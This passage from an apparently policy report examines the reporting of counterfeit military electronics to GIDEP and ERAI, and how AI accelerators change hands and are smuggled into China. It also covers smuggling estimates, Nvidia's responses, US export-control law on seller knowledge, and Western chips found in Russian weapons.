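The fall in the total is poor evidence for either explanation, because the 2011 figure was unusual. Late in 2010, GIDEP briefly allowed companies to file reports without naming the supplier. Independent distributors and test laboratories filed 224 reports in fiscal 2011 and 15 the next year. Everyone else filed 37 reports in 2011, 111 in 2012 and 29 in 2015. Most of the drop from 261 to 43 therefore came from the end of that exception, and much of the rest from the end of the search through old stock.

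Five companies filed 43 per cent of the reports, with 103 from three independent distributors and 122 from two equipment makers. One distributor was named in 30 reports, all filed by a single equipment maker within seven months. A policy change at one of these companies could have affected the annual count as much as a change in the number of counterfeits.

Internal records are better evidence of under-reporting. GAO looked at a quality database that the Navy runs and several defence agencies use. Between October 2010 and August 2015, staff had labelled 268 reports in it as suspect counterfeits, but GAO could clearly match only 10 to a GIDEP report. The Defense Logistics Agency was responsible for deciding whether to pass on 148 of the 268, and GAO identified only one resulting GIDEP report. Some of the suspicions had turned out to be wrong, but defence officials acknowledged that at least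 some of the missing cases should have been reported to GIDEP.

The evidence suggests that government agencies under-reported throughout the period. Contractors may well have been finding fewer counterfeits by 2015, as they told GAO, but the number of GIDEP reports is not enough to confirm this.

### Why the warnings came late

Defence officials told GAO that GIDEP was meant to give early warning, so that one buyer's discovery could stop others from buying the same parts. GAO gave three reasons why it did not do this well.

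The first was a lack of oversight. Three Pentagon offices shared responsibility for the policy on counterfeits, and none of them checked whether agencies were reporting. A senior official who worked on the policy did not know how few reports the Defense Logistics Agency had filed.

Agencies and contractors also differed on how much evidence they needed before reporting a part. A Navy laboratory in Crane, Indiana, scored each suspect part based on the reliability of the tests it had failed, and reported the part once the score passed a threshold, which generally took a week to a month. One contractor reported a part at the first sign of a problem. The Defense Logistics Agency first reported a part only as "nonconforming", which did not indicate fraud, and waited for a criminal investigation before calling it counterfeit. Those investigations could take five to seven years. An official at the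 agency told GAO that he disagreed with its policy of reporting suspect parts because he thought GIDEP should hold only confirmed cases.

Some officials feared that an early report would alert a suspect and damage a prosecution. But the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which investigates such cases, told GAO that it rarely needed to delay a report, and that warnings took priority when a part posed a safety risk.

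The third problem was access. Industry accounted for 96 per cent of the downloads of counterfeit reports from GIDEP, but 29 of the 43 reports that government agencies had filed were open only to government users. Contractors could have been buying parts that an agency had already identified as suspect.

The Pentagon agreed to fix all three problems and planned to issue new instructions in fiscal year 2017. According to GAO, it issued them in August 2022. The instructions assign responsibility for oversight, refer staff to guidance on when a part counts as suspect, and explain when to restrict access. GAO then closed its recommendations because the instructions had been issued, which does not show that agencies now report more.

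Even prompt reports are of limited use if they identify only the part. ERAI found that 81 per cent of the parts reported to it in 2025 had not been reported to it before, so a buyer who checked part numbers against ERAI's past reports would have been warned about fewer than one in five of them. The supplier's name is often more useful, because a company that sells one counterfeit may sell others under different part numbers, as L-3 learned with Hong Dark. But almost half of the 526 GIDEP reports did not name the supplier.

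### The fear of lawsuits

Contractors had a reason to leave out a supplier's name: they told GAO that accusing a supplier could damage a business relationship or lead to a lawsuit if the part turned out to be genuine. They disagreed about whether the protection in section 818 was good enough. It covers only companies that made a "reasonable effort" to check the part, and a company might have to defend its effort in court, which is expensive even if it wins.

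The amnesty of late 2010 removed this risk by withholding the supplier's name. Reports increased, but contractors told GAO that the reports were hard to act on, since buyers often needed the supplier's name to find the parts in their own stock. Some contractors suggested withholding the name of the company that filed the report instead, or having the government file it for them. Officials also told GAO that contractors building space equipment had worked with GIDEP to set up a private system for sharing early warnings based on limited information.

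ERAI already publishes reports without naming the company that filed them, though it gives details of the part and often the supplier. Its paying members are mostly independent brokers, along with some equipment makers and government users. From 2011 to 2015, it received more than 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeits, over seven times as many as GIDEP. ERAI and government officials told GAO that anonymity was the main reason for the difference.

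The comparison exaggerates the effect of anonymity, because ERAI also covers commercial electronics, and GAO did not check the reliability of ERAI's data. Different companies also report to ERAI and GIDEP. Equipment makers filed a third of the GIDEP reports in GAO's audit, but they reported less than 1 per cent of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025. Independent distributors and test laboratories reported 80 per cent. These groups also filed many reports during GIDEP's amnesty, which is some evidence that they respond to protection from lawsuits.

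### What ERAI's counts show

ERAI, which has published more recent figures than GAO, recorded 768 suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts in 2022, 786 in 2023, 1,055 in 2024 and 748 in 2025.

*2024 Annual Report* (Akhoundov, 2025) gives the rise in 2024 as 25 per cent, but the counts rose 34 per cent, from 786 to 1,055. Akhoundov appears to have divided the increase of 269 by the 2024 total instead of the 2023 total.

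Neither percentage is a good measure of counterfeiting, because most of the increase came from a single batch of 248 counterfeit fan assemblies that the US government reported in May 2024. Without that batch, the total for 2024 would have been 807, a rise of about 3 per cent, and the fall in 2025 would have been about 7 per cent instead of 29. The number of counterfeits that companies report has been nearly flat for four years.

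The flat trend does not prove that the number of counterfeits in circulation has been steady. An article in the trade publication SMT007 Magazine (October 2024) noted that reports to ERAI fell in 2020 even though chip sales rose, because fewer people were at work to report. In 2025, reports fell while global chip sales rose by about 26 per cent. Akhoundov suggests that this may be because much of the growth came from high-end AI components, which are harder to counterfeit. If so, counts of counterfeits will be of little use for measuring the grey market in AI accelerators.

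### Limiting sellers and shifting costs

Data on suppliers, as well as the falling number of reports, support limiting where contractors can buy. GIDEP staff classified 88 per cent of the 319 suppliers named in the reports that GAO studied as independent distributors. GAO could not verify the classification, but it fits the cases that the Senate staff traced. Sending buyers to the maker first keeps them away from the sellers that most often supplied counterfeits.

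ERAI's data also support the rule. Obsolete parts made up 60 per cent of those reported to ERAI in 2025, but 36 per cent were still in production and on sale through authorized channels, up from 27 per cent in 2024. In 2024, readily available parts were reported more than twice as often as those with long waiting times. Buyers had bought these in-production parts on the open market when safer sellers had them, and a contractor that followed the Pentagon's order of sources would have avoided most of them.

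For parts that authorized sellers no longer had, the Defense Logistics Agency kept lists of approved suppliers. In 2016, one list had 39 distributors that could trace parts to the maker. Another had 20 suppliers that met the agency's standards for testing parts that could not be traced all the way to the maker. The agency audited them every two to five years and could make unannounced visits. If it had to buy from anyone else, it tested the part. A senior official told GAO that the lists still left enough suppliers for competition.

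There is less evidence about the effect of shifting costs. All seven large contractors that GAO interviewed had systems for avoiding counterfeits, as one would expect if counterfeits had become expensive for them. But at least three of the seven had set up such systems before the rule required them. The seven are also among the largest in the industry, so they are weak evidence about small companies. Some contractors warned that commercial suppliers that make only a small part of their sales to the government might stop selling to it, because the cost of complying would exceed the profit.

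The weakest part of the approach is its reliance on documents from the seller. The rule lets a contractor use paperwork to show where a part came from, even though sellers can reuse a copied certificate. Other checks use records that the seller does not control. A manufacturer knows how many parts it made, so it can sometimes detect when more are on offer. Omnetics, a connector manufacturer, found distributors in China offering more of its products than it had made, according to ERAI's report on 2025. In 2015 the Defense Logistics Agency began a pilot programme that shared information about its inventory with the original manufacturers so that they could help identify counterfeits.

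### Suppliers further down the chain

Contractors have to pass the requirements on to their subcontractors, who must do the same with theirs. The Pentagon has a contract only with the company at the top, so it depends on each company to bind the next. Three of the seven contractors told GAO that they had no difficulty doing this. The other four met resistance from subcontractors that believed the rule did not apply to them, in at least one case because those subcontractors were not subject to the Cost Accounting Standards.

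If the main contractor was too small to be covered by the Cost Accounting Standards, neither it nor its suppliers had to set up a detection system or report to GIDEP under that clause. Two contractors told GAO that many of the riskiest suppliers sold to such companies. Most of the Defense Logistics Agency's contractors were also too small to be covered, although the agency required companies on its approved lists to report.

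The rules have since expanded. *Sources of Electronic Parts* also applies to small contractors, who must follow the order of sources and trace or test parts, but it does not require them to report to GIDEP. Government-wide procurement rules now include a separate clause on reporting defective items, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

In 2015 the agency that oversees defence contracts found that about 80 per cent of the suppliers it reviewed had processes for tracing parts, and about 70 per cent had processes for reporting and isolating suspect ones. A supplier could have a tracing process and still be unable to trace a particular part, and the agency had not yet reviewed any individual contract for compliance with the 2014 rule. GAO's 2025 findings showed that the Pentagon still knew little about most of its suppliers.

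A report that names only the last seller can hide an earlier supplier of counterfeit parts. In 2012 the Air Force barred a subcontractor from government work for supplying counterfeit electronics, but did not report it to GIDEP. The main contractor filed reports on some of the parts but named only the distributor that had sold them. Other buyers could not tell from these reports that they should check whether their own distributors had bought from the same subcontractor.

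ERAI gives suppliers a reason to reveal their sources. When it receives a complaint about a part, it asks the supplier where the part came from. According to SMT007 Magazine, the supplier will not say about 32 per cent of the time, and ERAI then publishes that supplier's name as the source of the counterfeit.

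## How do AI accelerators change hands after the first sale?

AI accelerators usually change hands inside servers, and after the first few sales the buyer and seller may be the only ones with a record of the transfer. In most known smuggling cases, a company that looked legitimate bought servers or boards from an established seller and sent them on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The true figure could be less than half of that or more than double.

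### From the maker to the first user

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, typically the largest cloud providers. Other users buy complete servers from builders such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and the rest buy through distributors and resellers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), there are only a few large distributors, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. They usually sell to resellers rather than final users. Most resellers are small, and they operate all over the world.

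Accelerators rarely change hands individually. A server builder often receives H100s on a baseboard, a circuit board that connects up to eight of them, and installs the baseboard in a server. The chips, the baseboard and the server each have their own serial numbers, so one machine can have ten or more. The server builder is in the best position to know which chips are in which machine. A reseller two steps later may record only the server's serial number, or just the model and quantity.

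The US government's records start with the export. The exporter files the details of each shipment electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see them. These filings and licence applications give quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that they show how much a customer has received over time, not what it has now. General export rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Operators that BIS has approved in advance as "Data Center Validated End Users" must keep them and report twice a year.

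A sale within the United States normally requires no export filing, and smugglers have exploited this. In October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. It told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo's invoice would have been accurate about the goods and the customer, but it would not have shown where the boards were going.

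### From the first user to scrap

There is little published evidence about what happens to AI accelerators after installation, partly because few are old enough to have had a second owner. The H100 came out in March 2023 and its successor, the Blackwell generation, in December 2024. The table shows what records ordinary business practice would produce at each step, though actual practice will vary.

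| Event | Identifier that travels | Who is likely to have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Maker sells to a server builder | Chip and board numbers | Maker and builder |
| Builder, distributor or reseller sells a server | Server number, with the chip and board numbers inside | Each company, for its own purchase and sale |
| Installation | Server number, and sometimes chip numbers | Data centre |
| Warranty swap | Numbers of the failed and replacement parts | Customer, and the maker or seller that handles the claim |
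| Independent repair | Chip number, if the shop moves the chip to another board | Repair shop, if it keeps one |
| Lease | Server number | Leasing company and data centre |
| Insolvency sale | Server number or just a lot description | Insolvency administrator and buyer |
| Second-hand sale | Server or board number | Seller and buyer |
| Scrapping | Often only weight or a count of pieces | Scrap dealer |

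Even a legitimate repair can make a record wrong. Suppose one of the eight chips in a server fails and a technician replaces the whole baseboard. The server keeps its serial number but now contains eight different chips. The old board may go to a repair centre and later into a different customer's machine, perhaps in another country. A record that lists only servers would not show this change, or a theft in which someone removed the baseboard and left the rest of the server in its rack.

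Chip serial numbers are therefore better than server serial numbers for tracking computing power, but they are harder to check. An inspector can read a server's number from its label, but usually has to open the machine or query it electronically to get the chips' numbers. People can also fake both labels and electronic readings. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, citing Reuters, reported that some customers had copied Supermicro servers' serial numbers onto other servers, and some smugglers had changed the number shown by the server's operating system. Supermicro told Reuters that it followed all US export requirements.

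A chip's maker could learn from a warranty claim who holds the chip, but second-hand buyers may have no warranty. The warranty on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, covers only the original purchase and excludes anyone who acquires the machine used. Contracts for data-centre chips may differ. For some products, Nvidia's *Product Warranties* also directs customers to contact their distributor or reseller first, so the maker may not be the first company to learn of a fault.

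When servers are leased, the leasing company owns them and the data centre holds them. The leasing company has good reason to list each server individually, because it wants to take them back or sell them when the lease ends. A chain-of-custody record needs to name both companies, since an export regulator cares about who can use the chips as well as who could sell them.

If the data centre goes bankrupt, an administrator sells its equipment to pay creditors. The administrator may know little about export controls, and the staff who kept the inventory may have left. A dealer could buy the servers in one lot, described only by model and quantity, and split them among many buyers. This is how the defence trade lost track of the transistors that Thomson Broadcast sent away as scrap. A working accelerator is much less likely to reach a scrap dealer because it is worth too much. But that value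 would also make it attractive for an owner to falsely report a chip as destroyed, since nobody would expect to see it again.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, shows how large the gap between deliveries and inventory can be. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI) from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia had counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have been in storage, sold lawfully or diverted, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

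### The routes into China

Smugglers have used shell companies and sent chips through countries where US controls were looser. In one Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front. According to prosecutors, the scheme sent 400 Nvidia A100s, an older model, to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten HPE supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s.

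Trade data shows a similar pattern. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each. The total is about half a per cent of the $2.5 billion in servers at issue in the Supermicro case, the largest in Epoch AI's table. C4ADS could count only shipments whose records named the chips, and a careful smuggler would avoid naming them.

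Descriptions in shipping records can also be wrong. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found a shipment to China labelled "GeForce NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming and creative work and the H100 is a data-centre chip. The group suspected that someone was trying to disguise restricted chips, though the label could have been a clerk's mistake. A serial number would have identified the goods.

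C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers the Chinese end of the trade, using procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It counts at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes bought for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The chips were often a small item in a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

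These contracts are good evidence that restricted chips were on sale in China, but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. One state-owned institute bought four A100s, for example, and the contracts don't show when those chips arrived. Grunewald and Fist (2025) note in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 ban.

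### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has a list of smuggled chips, so researchers start with known cases and estimate how many remain undetected. Epoch AI estimated the scale of smuggling in two ways, one starting with chips leaving legitimate channels and the other with chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on court cases and investigative journalism from 2024 and 2025. The cases in its table add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two unproven cases, Supermicro with about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed with about 111,000, make up nearly 90 per cent of that total. The Supermicro indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI therefore reduced the totals to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived.

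It then divided the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists had found. Its median for this detection rate is about 25 per cent, and the main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). If the known cases had brought 150,000 H100e into China, a detection rate of 25 per cent would imply a true total of 600,000. At 10 per cent the total would be 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it would be under 190,000. The assumed rate affects the total more than any single case does, and there is little evidence to narrow it.

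Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argued, plausibly, that catching one repeat smuggler often reveals earlier shipments. But the detection rate for chips could well be lower, because US investigators generally can't demand records in China the way tax authorities can demand a taxpayer's.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated 38 to 150 vendors and annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. With 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, close to the geometric mean of each range, the total would be 120,000 chips. A few very large vendors would raise the total considerably.

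Vendors are relatively easy to find, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China and sellers need to advertise. Buyers who arrange their own imports are harder to detect. Epoch AI assumed that vendors and brokers handled 82 per cent of smuggled chips (median, with a 90 per cent interval of 57 to 96 per cent) and scaled up its total to cover the rest. In the example above, dividing 120,000 by 0.82 gives about 146,000. Epoch AI chose a high share because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. But such cases may be the easiest to discover, so the 82 per cent is an informed guess.

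The diversion model gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and the resale model about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged simulated results from both, with more weight on the diversion model, and got a median of 660,000 with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging narrowed the interval and raised the median. The two models also share some evidence, since five cases appear in both. The separate models' wider intervals, 180,000 to 1.6 million for diversion and 230,000 to 2.3 million for resale, probably reflect the uncertainty better.

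All these figures leave out chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

The main earlier estimate, by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The table compares their model with Epoch AI's, using Epoch AI's conversion to H100e. Entries are medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

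| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The two estimates for 2024 are fairly close in number of chips. They differ more in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were A100s. Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for the number of vendors and their sales largely from CNAS, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

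Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of around 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in total. Grunewald and Fist warned that the data was probably unreliable. Brokers often advertise parts they do not hold, so several listings may refer to the same chips.

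Their estimates have also changed a lot. In October 2023, they gave a 50 per cent chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year was eleven times as high. By then, several news organizations had reported deals involving hundreds or thousands of chips.

### Accelerators and military parts as goods to track

AI accelerators are easier to track than most military parts, partly because they are expensive and come in few models. It also helps that Nvidia is still in business and should be able to say when it made a particular H100 and who bought it first. The Pentagon, by contrast, has to track a huge number of part types from many companies, some of which have closed. Accelerators are also new enough that many have had only one or two owners, so an investigator who starts now could still find most of the companies involved.

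A maker's production total is less useful for detecting smuggling than for detecting counterfeits. The connector manufacturer Omnetics could tell something was wrong when Chinese distributors offered more of its parts than it had made. Smuggling does not create extra chips, so every H100 on sale in Shenzhen can be genuine and the total will still match Nvidia's production records.

Data-centre chips also need electricity, cooling and fast networks. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw seven megawatts before cooling. A large cluster is therefore hard to hide, but an outsider cannot tell from its size whose chips are inside or how they got there. Small purchases, such as those of the Chinese universities, do not stand out.

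AI accelerator users depend on the maker's software more than capacitor buyers do. Nvidia can make smuggled chips less useful by refusing updates and technical help to the people who hold them. But this also makes the chips harder to track, because a holder who expects to be turned away has no reason to contact Nvidia, and Nvidia loses a chance to see the chip's serial number.

AI accelerators are expensive enough to justify keeping a record of each one, but their high price also makes diversion profitable. A counterfeiter of cheap components has to sell far more of them to make the same money. One alleged smuggler in Epoch AI's table, identified as Leslie Zhou, handled about 2,000 chips that would have cost around $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for about $103 million. Another, "Mike", sold 4,800 chips that would have cost $180 million and received $230 million, a much smaller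 margin. Epoch AI says resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, whereas Grunewald and Fist found reports that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States. The margin probably varies with the model and with how tightly governments enforce export controls.

Military parts bought from brokers tend to be for old equipment that still needs them, whereas demand for smuggled accelerators is strongest for the newest models. That demand lasts as long as Chinese buyers cannot get comparable chips legally. Case-by-case licensing of H200 sales to China has not yet changed this much. Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that Nvidia had earned nothing from its licences and did not know whether China would allow the imports, according to The Next Web (2026).

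Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and hold 72 GPUs, but customers can also buy smaller servers and baseboards that are easier to transport, like those a courier flew to Hong Kong for Hao Global. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

### How Nvidia's position changed

For much of 2025, Nvidia denied that smuggling was a serious problem. In May, chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the systems were too big to smuggle easily, Fortune reported. In July, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally within a few months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" because the company supported only authorized products, according to Newsio (2025). After later reports that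 smugglers had built sham data centres to deceive inspectors, Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the reports, according to Gizmodo.

Nvidia's argument about support concerned whether smuggling was worthwhile, not whether it happened. The company was still making this argument in 2026, after authorities in Taiwan detained one of its employees over alleged forgery and breach of trust connected with the Supermicro case. Nobody accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* quoted the company as calling smuggling a "nonstarter" because the chips would get no service, support or updates. The volume of trade suggests that many buyers accepted this.

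Nvidia changed its actions before it changed its public statements. Huang testified in December 2026 that he had learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia later learned Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. An investigation is not proof of diversion, but Huang already knew of this one when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

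Nvidia also cut its list of authorized customers in Asia by more than half, after inspections and phone calls to check that the customers were real businesses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. Wccftech reported that the software had no "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely.

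On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 22 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, so the software probably covered around 1 per cent of that computing power or less.

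Some resellers accept closer tracking if it gets their orders approved. Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with an Asian hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the Fleet Intelligence software if doing so got its orders approved. He also complained that Malaysian customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of checks, and worried that the new US rules would end up "vilifying an entire region".

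Huang publicly acknowledged the smuggling for the first time on 3 December 2026, when he told a Senate Banking Committee hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and said that Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control how its chips moved after sale. He said the company, like the senators, was learning from the news about businesses that might be affiliated with Megaspeed.

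Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he promised to share information with the government. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That could be true even if the highest estimates of smuggling are right, because Nvidia often does not know who has its chips after the first sale.

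## Does the law make sellers follow chips past the first buyer?

US export law makes sellers follow chips past the first buyer only to a limited extent. A chip maker or server builder must check its own customer and act on warning signs, but it is not normally responsible for what happens after a distributor resells. Every later owner must obey the same export rules in any country, but US officials struggle to enforce them against dealers abroad, especially where the local government allows the sale.

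### What counts as knowledge

When somebody else diverts a chip, the original seller's liability usually depends on what it knew. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others.

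Carlson and Huneke's *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)* notes that US law on bribing foreign officials has defined knowledge the same way since 1988, eight years before the export regulations adopted that definition. It cites a bribery case in which the defendant knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, especially in its privatizations. He also knew of press reports that his business partner had acted corruptly, and he put shell companies between himself and that partner. Together, these facts were enough to show awareness of a high probability of bribery. A chip seller could be in a similar position if it read reports that a customer was diverting chips and then accepted an order from that customer's newly formed subsidiary.

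In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of knowledge, which would have made it easier to hold a seller liable for missing what a sensible seller would have noticed. The definition Carlson and Huneke quoted twenty years later has no such standard, so carelessness does not necessarily count as knowledge.

A company can commit some violations unknowingly. Carlson and Huneke describe civil enforcement as a strict-liability system, so BIS can penalize a company for shipping a controlled chip without the required licence even if the company's mistake was honest.

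### From a warning sign to a duty to ask

Under the "Know Your Customer" guidance from BIS, a seller should start by looking for "red flags" before a sale, which are circumstances that suggest an illegal export. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer who offers cash for something that buyers normally finance, declines routine installation or maintenance, or names a freight company as the final destination.

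If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer tells it without checking it. If there are, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the country of destination, and decide whether the answers explain the problem. If they do not, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it knew about the violation.

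Sellers may not avoid the duty by deliberately avoiding bad news. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of a company telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the real destination. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a salesperson's suspicion can make the company liable even if the salesperson never tells the compliance office.

The ban on self-blinding covers information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. It does not require the company to look for more, which mattered a great deal in the Russian case.

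For AI chips, BIS added more specific warning signs in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They include a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, a company with almost no online presence, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. Several apply to customers inside the United States, where Hao Global bought its H100 boards. BIS suggests that sellers ask any customer planning to resell for the next customer's name and address, and for a promise to pass the export rules on to later buyers. These checks are recommendations, but the law firm A&O Shearman warned in *AI diffusion rule rescinded* that skipping them could increase a penalty.

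Distributors are a hard case because they may buy for stock without knowing who their customers will be. The general guidance treats an order as a red flag if the seller cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods, and it mentions advanced computing items in particular. The 2025 guidance allows for this uncertainty by letting a customer state that it is buying for stock and estimate how likely it is to sell abroad.

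Suppose a server builder sells 50 servers to a European distributor, which names a local cloud company as the user. The builder checks the cloud company and finds nothing wrong. The cloud company takes 30 servers, and the distributor sells the other 20 to a dealer, who sends them to Shenzhen without a licence. The dealer has broken US law. The distributor has also broken it if it knew of the dealer's plan or ignored signs of it. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the builder is not liable unless it knew that the reseller intended to divert the servers.

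If the builder later learns where the 20 servers went, for instance because somebody in Shenzhen asks for technical help, the distributor's next order comes with a red flag and the builder may have to refuse it. A seller can therefore lose a customer by finding out about a diversion, but it loses nothing by not knowing, as long as it did not deliberately avoid the facts.

### Does the law follow the goods?

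The dealer in this example is liable even if it has never dealt with an American company, because a controlled chip remains subject to US rules each time it changes hands. The same is true of many chips made abroad with American technology. US officials describe this principle as "the law follows the goods".

US officials have three main ways to act against a foreign company. BIS can fine it without another government's consent. The Justice Department can indict the people involved and seek their extradition. BIS can also put the company on the Entity List, after which anyone sending it controlled US goods needs a licence. BIS can list a company that has acted against US interests even if it has not broken a rule.

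All three depend on the target having something to lose. A small dealer with no American assets can ignore a fine, and China is unlikely to extradite someone for a sale that Chinese law permits. A listed company can carry on under a new name, so BIS tells sellers to check whether new customers share senior managers with a listed company. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without agreements between governments, because it requires access to company records and possibly inspections abroad.

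Some governments allow the resale or organize it. Dealers in China can sell export-controlled chips openly. Russia runs a "parallel imports" scheme that lets companies import Western goods without the trademark owner's permission. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026), a Russian minister put these imports at $20.9 billion for January to November 2025, down 45 per cent from $37.9 billion a year earlier. Officials and analysts attributed the fall to border disruptions and tighter Russian controls, so the drop is not evidence that Western enforcement worked.

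### Western chips in Russian weapons

Russia's purchases of Western chips are the closest defence precedent for AI chip smuggling. In both cases, the chips are generally genuine and nobody is cheating the buyers. The main difference is that most of the chips Russia buys are cheap, general-purpose products sold by the million.

Investigators have counted the foreign parts in weapons recovered in Ukraine. The first three counts below come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), and the last from TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*.

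| Date | Who counted | Foreign parts | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank | 450 | 318 (71%) |
| June 2023 | KSE Institute, at the Kyiv School of Economics | 1,057 | About two-thirds |
| February 2024 | Ukraine's National Agency for Corruption Prevention | 2,797 | 2,007 (72%) |
| August 2026 | Ukrainian authorities | 5,816, in 202 weapon systems | Not given |

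The totals grow as investigators take apart more weapons, so a rising total does not show that Russia is using more foreign parts. A part's American origin also does not show who sold it to Russia.

Date codes are better evidence that the trade has continued. According to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), a drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026. If the dates are genuine, the chips reached the drone within about eight months of manufacture and cannot have come from stock bought before the war. Counterfeiters do change date codes, so only the makers could confirm them. In September, Livingstone's *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (2026) reported that Russia was still building those missiles with dozens of American and European components.

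### What the makers could trace

The Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority staff examined four American chip makers whose products investigators had often found in Russian weapons. Conflict Armament Research, a group that documents weapons on the battlefield, sends makers "trace requests", giving the markings on a recovered chip and asking for batch numbers, distributors and end users. The table shows what the staff found, mostly as of mid-2024.

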